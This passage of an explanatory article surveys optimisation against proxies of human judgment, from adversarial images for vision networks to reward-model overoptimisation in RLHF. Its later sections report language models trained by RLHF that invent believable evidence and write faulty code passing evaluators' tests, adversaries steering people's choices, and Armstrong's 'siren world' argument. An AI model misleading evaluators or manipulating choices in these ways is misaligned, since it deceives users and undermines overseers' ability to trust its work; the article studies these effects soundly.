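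Even two excellent networks could get this score. If each agreed with people on 99% of photographs and they never made a mistake on the same one, every disagreement would be a mistake by one of them, and each would be correct on half of the photographs they disagreed about. The score measures how the errors are divided between the networks, not how common they are.

However, the design did not force each network to score 50%. If one network had matched people closely, it could have scored about 86%, leaving the other three with an average of 38%. Reznik and colleagues confirmed this with simulated participants whose answers followed one network's preferences. That network scored between 85.5% and 87.9% on its own pictures.

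In none of the six comparisons did people agree with one network significantly more often than with the other. The most uneven split was 57.9% to 42.1%. Agreement with each network also stayed close to 50% on pictures that all ten people classified the same way, so indecision among the participants can't explain the result.

A measure that takes confidence into account isn't limited in the same way, because a network can be penalized less for its wrong answers if it is unsure of them. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match, ConvNeXt-L scored 0.15 and ResNet-101 scored 0.10. Both scores were significantly above zero but far below the noise ceiling. The scores of the two self-attention networks did not differ significantly from zero.

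### Networks that took no part in the search

Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 other robust networks that had not been used to make or choose the pictures, so the design did not fix their average agreement with participants. These networks agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the networks' agreement was about 55% of the way from chance to the level between two people.

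The 81.3% figure is below the noise ceiling of 85.9% to 88.1% for the full set of pictures because a group's majority predicts a person's answer better than one other individual does. With ten answers per picture, the ceiling's two bounds differ only when people split five to five. The 2.2-point gap therefore means that people split evenly on about 4% of the pictures, or roughly 44, and most of the pictures were not ambiguous to people as a group.

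This comparison is still somewhat unfair to the networks. The search picked pictures on which robust networks disagree, and the 17 resemble the four it used. Nobody had searched for pictures on which people disagree. Reznik and colleagues accept that such a search may expose individual observers' own weaknesses. The small effects in Wei and colleagues' two-person test are early evidence that it might, at least for handwritten digits.

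The four original networks also did much better on pictures made with other networks, agreeing with people on 64.6% to 72.0% of answers. Much of each network's failure on its own pictures was therefore specific to that network, as Feather and colleagues had found with metamers. Among the 17, neither size nor resistance to attack was significantly related to agreement with people.

The mismatch arises partly because robust training does not directly train a network to classify pictures far from its training photographs. BigGAN can generate such pictures, and people still classify most of them consistently.

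### Repairing a proxy with people's answers

Once a proxy's errors have been found, the obvious next step is to train it on the answers people gave. Wei and colleagues' increase from 0.08 to 0.74 shows that this can work very well for new pictures of the same kind. But their held-out pictures came from the same generator and original classifiers as the fine-tuning pictures, so they don't show what a new search against the fine-tuned network would find.

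For example, the faulty model of a neuron described earlier predicted c + 3f when the true response was c. Fitting the model to responses to pictures from a search, in which f varies a great deal, would reduce its coefficient for f from 3 to 0.

Suppose the model has another error and predicts c + 3f + 2g, where g is a feature the first generator can't change. Fine-tuning removes f, which fully corrects the model on every picture the first generator can make, but leaves c + 2g. A search with a different generator that can change g would then change it twice as much as c. For a total change of length 1, the prediction would rise by 2.24 and the true response by only 0.45.

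Real networks are harder to repair, because changing some weights to correct one error can create others. Nguyen and colleagues kept finding fooling images after many rounds of retraining. Testing a repair therefore requires running a new search against the repaired proxy and showing the resulting images to a new group of people. Wei and colleagues' laboratory experiment comes close to this, since it searched against fine-tuned networks. Its gains were much smaller than the improvement on held-out pictures might suggest.

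Fine-tuning also makes it harder to tell which model resembles people. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, studied this with 20 vision networks and 4.5 million human judgments of which of three photographs is the odd one out. They adjusted each network's features to fit the human judgments, then used one adjusted network at a time to simulate participants. They then refitted all 20 original networks to the simulated judgments and checked whether the network that had produced them fit them best.

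Even with millions of simulated answers, the test identified the network that had produced them less than 80% of the time. Chance would give 5%, but the test was favourable because that network was always among the candidates. Avitan and Golan found that fitting improves networks' predictions but makes different networks more alike, and so harder to tell apart. A fine-tuned proxy that predicts people well may therefore have been a poor model of human vision before fine-tuning.

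How a proxy works matters even to someone who only wants pictures that fool people, because a search can produce pictures unlike those in the human data. On such pictures, two proxies that fit the data equally well can make opposite predictions. To find these cases, researchers could fine-tune several proxies, search for pictures on which they disagree, collect people's answers, fine-tune all the proxies again and repeat.

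Each round needs new human answers, and the number of possible contests grows quickly with the number of classes. Each pair of networks has 56 ordered pairs of classes to test when there are eight classes, and 999,000 with ImageNet's 1,000. Golan and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the ideal method would choose the picture for which people's answers should most reduce uncertainty about which model is right, but they used a simpler score because this was too hard to calculate for large networks. The ideal method is known as Bayesian optimal experimental design, and according to the Kriegeskorte Lab's *New Publication* (2026), a review by Golan, Schütt and Kriegeskorte now connects it with controversial stimuli. Wei and colleagues propose using it to choose pictures for individual participants, so that a network can learn one person's judgements from fewer answers.

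## Searches that target choices and approval, 2014 to 2026

The same method can also target what people choose or approve of, but the goal is usually different. A vision scientist who evolves an illusion wants it to fool people, whereas a developer who searches for answers, plans or pictures that people will rate highly normally wants good ones, so one that only looks good is a failure.

In 2014, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong described an extreme case, a search through possible futures for the one people would rate highest. The argument has four steps.

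1. People can judge a future only by limited criteria, such as their values, the places they look and the summaries they read. These criteria are far simpler than a whole world.
2. A malicious and very capable AI could therefore design a "siren world", which looks irresistible on inspection but hides terrible suffering.
3. If an AI could design such a world, it is already among the possibilities, and a complete search would come across it without any malicious designer.
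4. Even if the search finds no siren world, the top scorer will probably be a "marketing world", optimised for seeming good. People in a truly good world wouldn't spend their days proving to a hypothetical inspector that they were happy, so a world devoted to appearances would outscore theirs.

Extra checks don't solve the problem, because the search then favours worlds that pass those checks too. Armstrong recommends searching less hard, for example by picking at random among all the worlds people would find acceptable, or considering only a few options. Twenty-five yes-or-no decisions give about 34 million futures (2²⁵), probably too few to include a marketing world by accident.

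Critics replied that the existence of terrible worlds with high ratings doesn't show that highly rated worlds are usually terrible. They also doubted that a lower standard would help, since a world that people rate less highly isn't necessarily better in the ways they failed to check. One defence is that deceptive worlds may be much rarer than acceptable ones. Nobody knows the real frequencies, but suppose one world in 10¹⁰⁰ is acceptable and one in 10¹²⁰ is deceptive. A random sample of 10¹¹⁰ worlds would then contain about ten billion acceptable worlds, with about a one in ten billion chance of containing a deceptive one.

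The dispute is mostly about what happens at the highest ratings. If the errors in people's ratings are independent and normally distributed, the selection formula given earlier supports the critics, because a higher rating always means a higher expected value. Armstrong's conclusion requires that relationship to fail at the highest ratings. Researchers can test whether it does only on choices smaller than worlds.

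### Steering people's choices

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (*Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, 2020) built a search that steers people's decisions during simple games. They trained a recurrent neural network, which keeps a memory of earlier events, to predict people's next choice. They then froze this network and trained a second one, the adversary, to steer the first network's choices by trial and error. New participants then played against the adversary.

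In one game, participants repeatedly chose between a left and a right square, and a smiley face meant that they had won a cent. Before each choice, the adversary set which squares would pay. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, but it was meant to make people prefer one of them, the target. The researchers trained the predictor on data from 484 people and tested the adversary on 157 others, who chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had no preference.

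The adversary mostly rewarded the target square when the participant was likely to choose it, and used up the other square's rewards when the participant was unlikely to notice. Participants therefore behaved fairly sensibly given the rewards they saw, but they were wrong about the two squares because the adversary controlled which rewards they saw.

Against the predictor of human choices, the adversary achieved 76.4%, so about three-quarters of the expected shift above 50% carried over to people. An adversary that Dezfouli and colleagues trained on a standard learning algorithm achieved only 58.1% against the same predictor, so the adversary's tactics depended on the chooser.

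Another game tested self-control. Participants saw 350 shapes and had to press the space bar for the common kind, 90% of the total, but not for the rare kind. The adversary could only choose when the rare shapes appeared, and it received no information about how the participant was doing. The 139 people who faced it averaged 11.7 errors, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The adversary placed more of the rare shapes late in the task, when people make more mistakes, but kept them spread out, presumably because a cluster would have made people more alert.

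The last game involved trust. In each of ten rounds, the participant received 20 units and could send some of them to the adversary. The experimenter tripled the amount sent, and the adversary decided how much to return. The researchers trained a selfish adversary to earn as much as possible and a fair one to make the two players' total earnings equal. Compared with a player making random repayments, the selfish adversary earned significantly more, and the fair one produced a significantly smaller gap in earnings. The selfish adversary made generous repayments early on, then cut them sharply and returned nothing in the last round.

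All three results are good evidence of transfer, because the adversaries learned entirely from a model and still influenced new people. The researchers warn that an adversary can push such a model into situations unlike its training data, where its predictions are poor. They kept their predictors very small to reduce this risk, and the games allowed only a few moves. A search over sentences or pictures has far more possible inputs, which gives it far more ways to exploit errors in its proxy.

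### How true reward rises and then falls

Language model developers run a much larger search for approval, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They ask people which of two answers is better and train a reward model, the proxy, to predict these preferences. They then adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as this kind of search gets stronger. Because human ratings would have cost too much, they used a large reward model as the "true" judge and trained smaller proxies on its preferences. They then tracked both scores as they optimised against the proxy.

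The simplest search they tried was best-of-n selection, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. They measured the strength of the search by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far the selected answers differ statistically from the model's ordinary ones. Rank the ordinary answers by proxy score from u = 0 for the worst to u = 1 for the best. Best-of-n selection makes answers at rank u more or less common by a factor of n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor among the selected answers, which works out to

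KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With d as the square root of this number, the true reward closely followed

R = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the proxy. The αd term is the gain from choosing better answers, and the βd² term is the loss from exploiting the proxy. At low d the gain dominates, but the loss grows faster. The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the true reward peaks at d = α/(2β), where the loss has cancelled exactly half of the gain.

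With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the true reward peaks at d = 2, where it equals 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1 and the KL divergence is 4. Solving log n − (n − 1)/n = 4 gives n ≈ 147.

| Answers to choose from (n) | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Picking from 60,000 answers would give a lower true reward than picking from ten, although the proxy's score would be higher. The decline is gradual because d grows very slowly with n. The true reward would return to zero only at d = 4, which takes about 24 million answers.

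Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000, where it still fitted well. For reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself, a slightly different curve fitted best:

R = d(α − β log d)

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that this second curve also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. The paper used GPT-4's preferences in place of the true reward.

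The decline supports Armstrong's side, at least for these proxies. Independent, normally distributed errors can't cause it. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep giving higher scores to longer answers even when people would find them too long.

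Larger proxies and more training data both raised the true reward. Gao and colleagues also calculated that retraining the proxy on fresh preferences over k rounds would add βd·log k to the final reward if α and β stayed the same. They did not test this prediction, and Nguyen and colleagues' retrained classifiers show that new rounds can keep uncovering new errors.

### How much more data helps

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the peak depends on the number of preferences used to train the proxy. In their theoretical model, the true rewards of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL limit of K, no method can raise the average true reward by more than roughly

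σ√(2 × min{K, log M})

This leaves out a factor for how many of the comparisons are relevant to a given question. The limit exists because M comparisons provide information about at most 2M answers, and the best of that many random draws lies only about √(2 log M) standard deviations above the mean. Searching harder doesn't raise the limit, because it adds no information beyond what the comparisons contain.

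The researchers tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true judge and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and used best-of-n selection with up to 8,192 answers. The peak true reward closely followed a linear function of √(log M), though for the smallest proxies log M fitted about equally well.

Either way, extra data brings rapidly diminishing returns. Increasing the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 multiplies √(log M) by only about 1.4. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the KL limit grow with log M. In best-of-n selection, this lets the number of candidates grow roughly in proportion to M. Using many more candidates than that risks over-optimisation.

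The true judge in this experiment was again a model. The curves describe how one model exploits another's errors, and people may not make the same kinds of errors.

### Pictures made to be preferred

Developers can tune an image generator in the same way as a language model. They show people pairs of pictures made from the same prompt, train a network to predict which picture people prefer, and adjust the generator's weights to raise the predicted preference. This tuning changes every picture the generator produces afterwards, whereas an ordinary search over images yields a single picture.

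Suppose people's approval of a picture is 4s − s², where s is its colour saturation, and that saturation in the training pictures is spread evenly between 0 and 1. A straight line with slope 3 accounts for about 99% of the variation in approval among those pictures, so a proxy that learned this line would look excellent. But approval peaks at s = 2 and falls back to zero at s = 4, while the proxy's score keeps rising. A developer could find the peak by saving the generator at several stages of tuning and asking new people to compare the pictures each version makes.

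*Visual Persuasion* (Cherep et al., 2026) edited pictures to influence choices, but used an existing AI model as the judge instead of a network trained on human preferences. It mainly studied vision-language models, which take both images and text and can shop or book hotels on a person's behalf. It optimised 100 photographs each of products, houses, hotels and job candidates.

Their own method, CVPO, keeps two competing versions of a photograph.

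1. An image-editing model makes both versions from written instructions.
2. Three AI judges compare the versions twice, with the order reversed. The program ignores any judge whose answer changes with the order.
3. A language model uses the judges' comments to write several replacements for the losing instructions.
4. The best replacement enters the next round, and the program stops when the votes are nearly even or it reaches 30 rounds.

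This resembles an evolutionary search with a population of two, except that the mutations come from a language model rather than from random changes. The researchers also adapted two existing methods, VTG and VFD, which improve a single set of instructions step by step.

They then tested the pictures on nine vision-language models and, in online experiments, on 154 people. The table shows how often people chose each version when it appeared beside one of the other two. The "plain edit" came from a simple instruction to make the picture more appealing, with no search.

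| Method | Original | Plain edit | Optimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| VTG | 30% | 62% | 62% |
| VFD | 30% | 56% | 68% |
| CVPO | 29% | 59% | 66% |

People strongly preferred the optimised pictures to the originals, but most of this effect came from the plain edit, which needed no search. The plain edit accounted for about two-thirds of VFD's total gain, four-fifths of CVPO's and all of VTG's. Only VFD's improvement over the plain edit was statistically significant.

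The differences between the methods didn't clearly carry over to people. In comparisons between the methods' final pictures, the nine models chose VTG's only 13% to 31% of the time, and seven of the nine chose CVPO's most often. People chose VTG's pictures 51% of the time, VFD's 48% and CVPO's 52%, and none of the differences was significant. Cherep and colleagues note that 154 people were too few to detect small differences, but a gap as large as the models' should have been easy to detect. Much of the search's gain over the plain edit therefore seems to have been specific to AI judges.

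It's also unclear whether the pictures fooled anyone. The successful edits added plants and better furniture to hotels, landscaping to houses and formal clothes to job candidates. People who choose a room for its better furniture have made no mistake if the picture is accurate. As with the altered photographs of dogs, the search may have changed what the picture shows rather than exploited a weakness in the viewer. An experimenter could separate these explanations by allowing only changes to lighting and framing, and telling participants that the rooms are identical.

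### Wrong answers that people approve

When people judge factual answers, the experimenter knows which answers are right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes wrong answers more convincing. The study compared language models before and after RLHF on two tasks.

In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. The researchers used two reward models for reading, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. The programming reward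 depended only on whether a program passed the two easiest tests, which imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

RLHF barely improved the models' accuracy, but people approved their answers more often. The last column shows how often people accepted a wrong answer before and after training.

| Task | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
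| Reading, specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the models were trained, and spent slightly longer on programs written after training, so lack of effort doesn't explain their mistakes. The trained models invented more believable evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. Those tests had played no part in the training, so the models had found weaknesses that the proxies and people shared.

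Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reran part of the experiment and found serious problems with the training, which they report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The program had cut the reading passages so short that about 86% to 88% no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and the reward models didn't see the passages. Since the language model usually couldn't learn the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it, training could only improve how convincing the argument sounded.

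Chandna and colleagues repeated the general-reward reading experiment with a newer language model, the full passages and revised prompts. This time, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again and kept the other changes, most of that improvement disappeared, but accuracy still didn't fall as the proxy's score rose. So cutting the passages explains much of the lost accuracy, but not all of the original result.

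The original team replied that they had limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators often can't read everything either. This is a reasonable defence of studying flawed feedback. But the paper presents the training as a standard procedure and doesn't mention these limits, so it is much weaker evidence about what RLHF normally does.

The criticism doesn't invalidate the human results. The critics reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the test on people, and nobody disputes that evaluators accepted more wrong answers from the trained models. Wen and colleagues' experiment is still useful evidence of transfer, since a search on a poor proxy produced arguments that misled people.

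*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top rating, a 48% increase. But on the Marketplace benchmark, the model also made more unverified claims, used more weasel words and empty rhetoric, and made more statements that were technically true but misleading. These results measure only the language, so they don't show how many people came to believe something false.

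### A better proxy can mislead people more

Searches for approval involve a quantity that searches for illusions lack, which is how good the option really is. The proxy's score is then

score = quality + people's error + proxy's error

An illusion search is meant to find inputs that people misjudge, but in a search for good answers, people's misjudgments get in the way, as do the learned fitness function's errors in predicting their judgments. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment left out the gap between what people label as good and what they really want.

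Suppose the three parts of the score (quality, people's error and the proxy's error) are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1, and a search picks the best of 1,000 options. The winner's score is about 5.6 (3.24 × √3), with about 1.9 from each part. If the proxy instead predicts people's ratings exactly, the winner's score is about 4.6 (3.24 × √2), with about 2.3 from quality and 2.3 from people's error. The winner is better than before, but people also overrate it by more, because perfecting the proxy removes only the proxy's errors and leaves theirs.

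Misleading answers differ from illusions when people check them. An illusion persists after the viewer has checked it, but an evaluator who finds an invented quotation can reject the answer. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, the correct answers came from several people working without a time limit, so people could find them given enough time. Longer viewing did little to help the people who saw Gaziv and colleagues' altered animals.

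Checking helps only if it reveals something that the search hasn't already optimised. The students tested the faulty programs, but the programs passed. Participants in Dezfouli and colleagues' reward game couldn't check, because they never saw what reward the other square would have given. Someone who picks a hotel because of the plants in its photograph can discover the mistake on arrival, but has probably already paid for the room.
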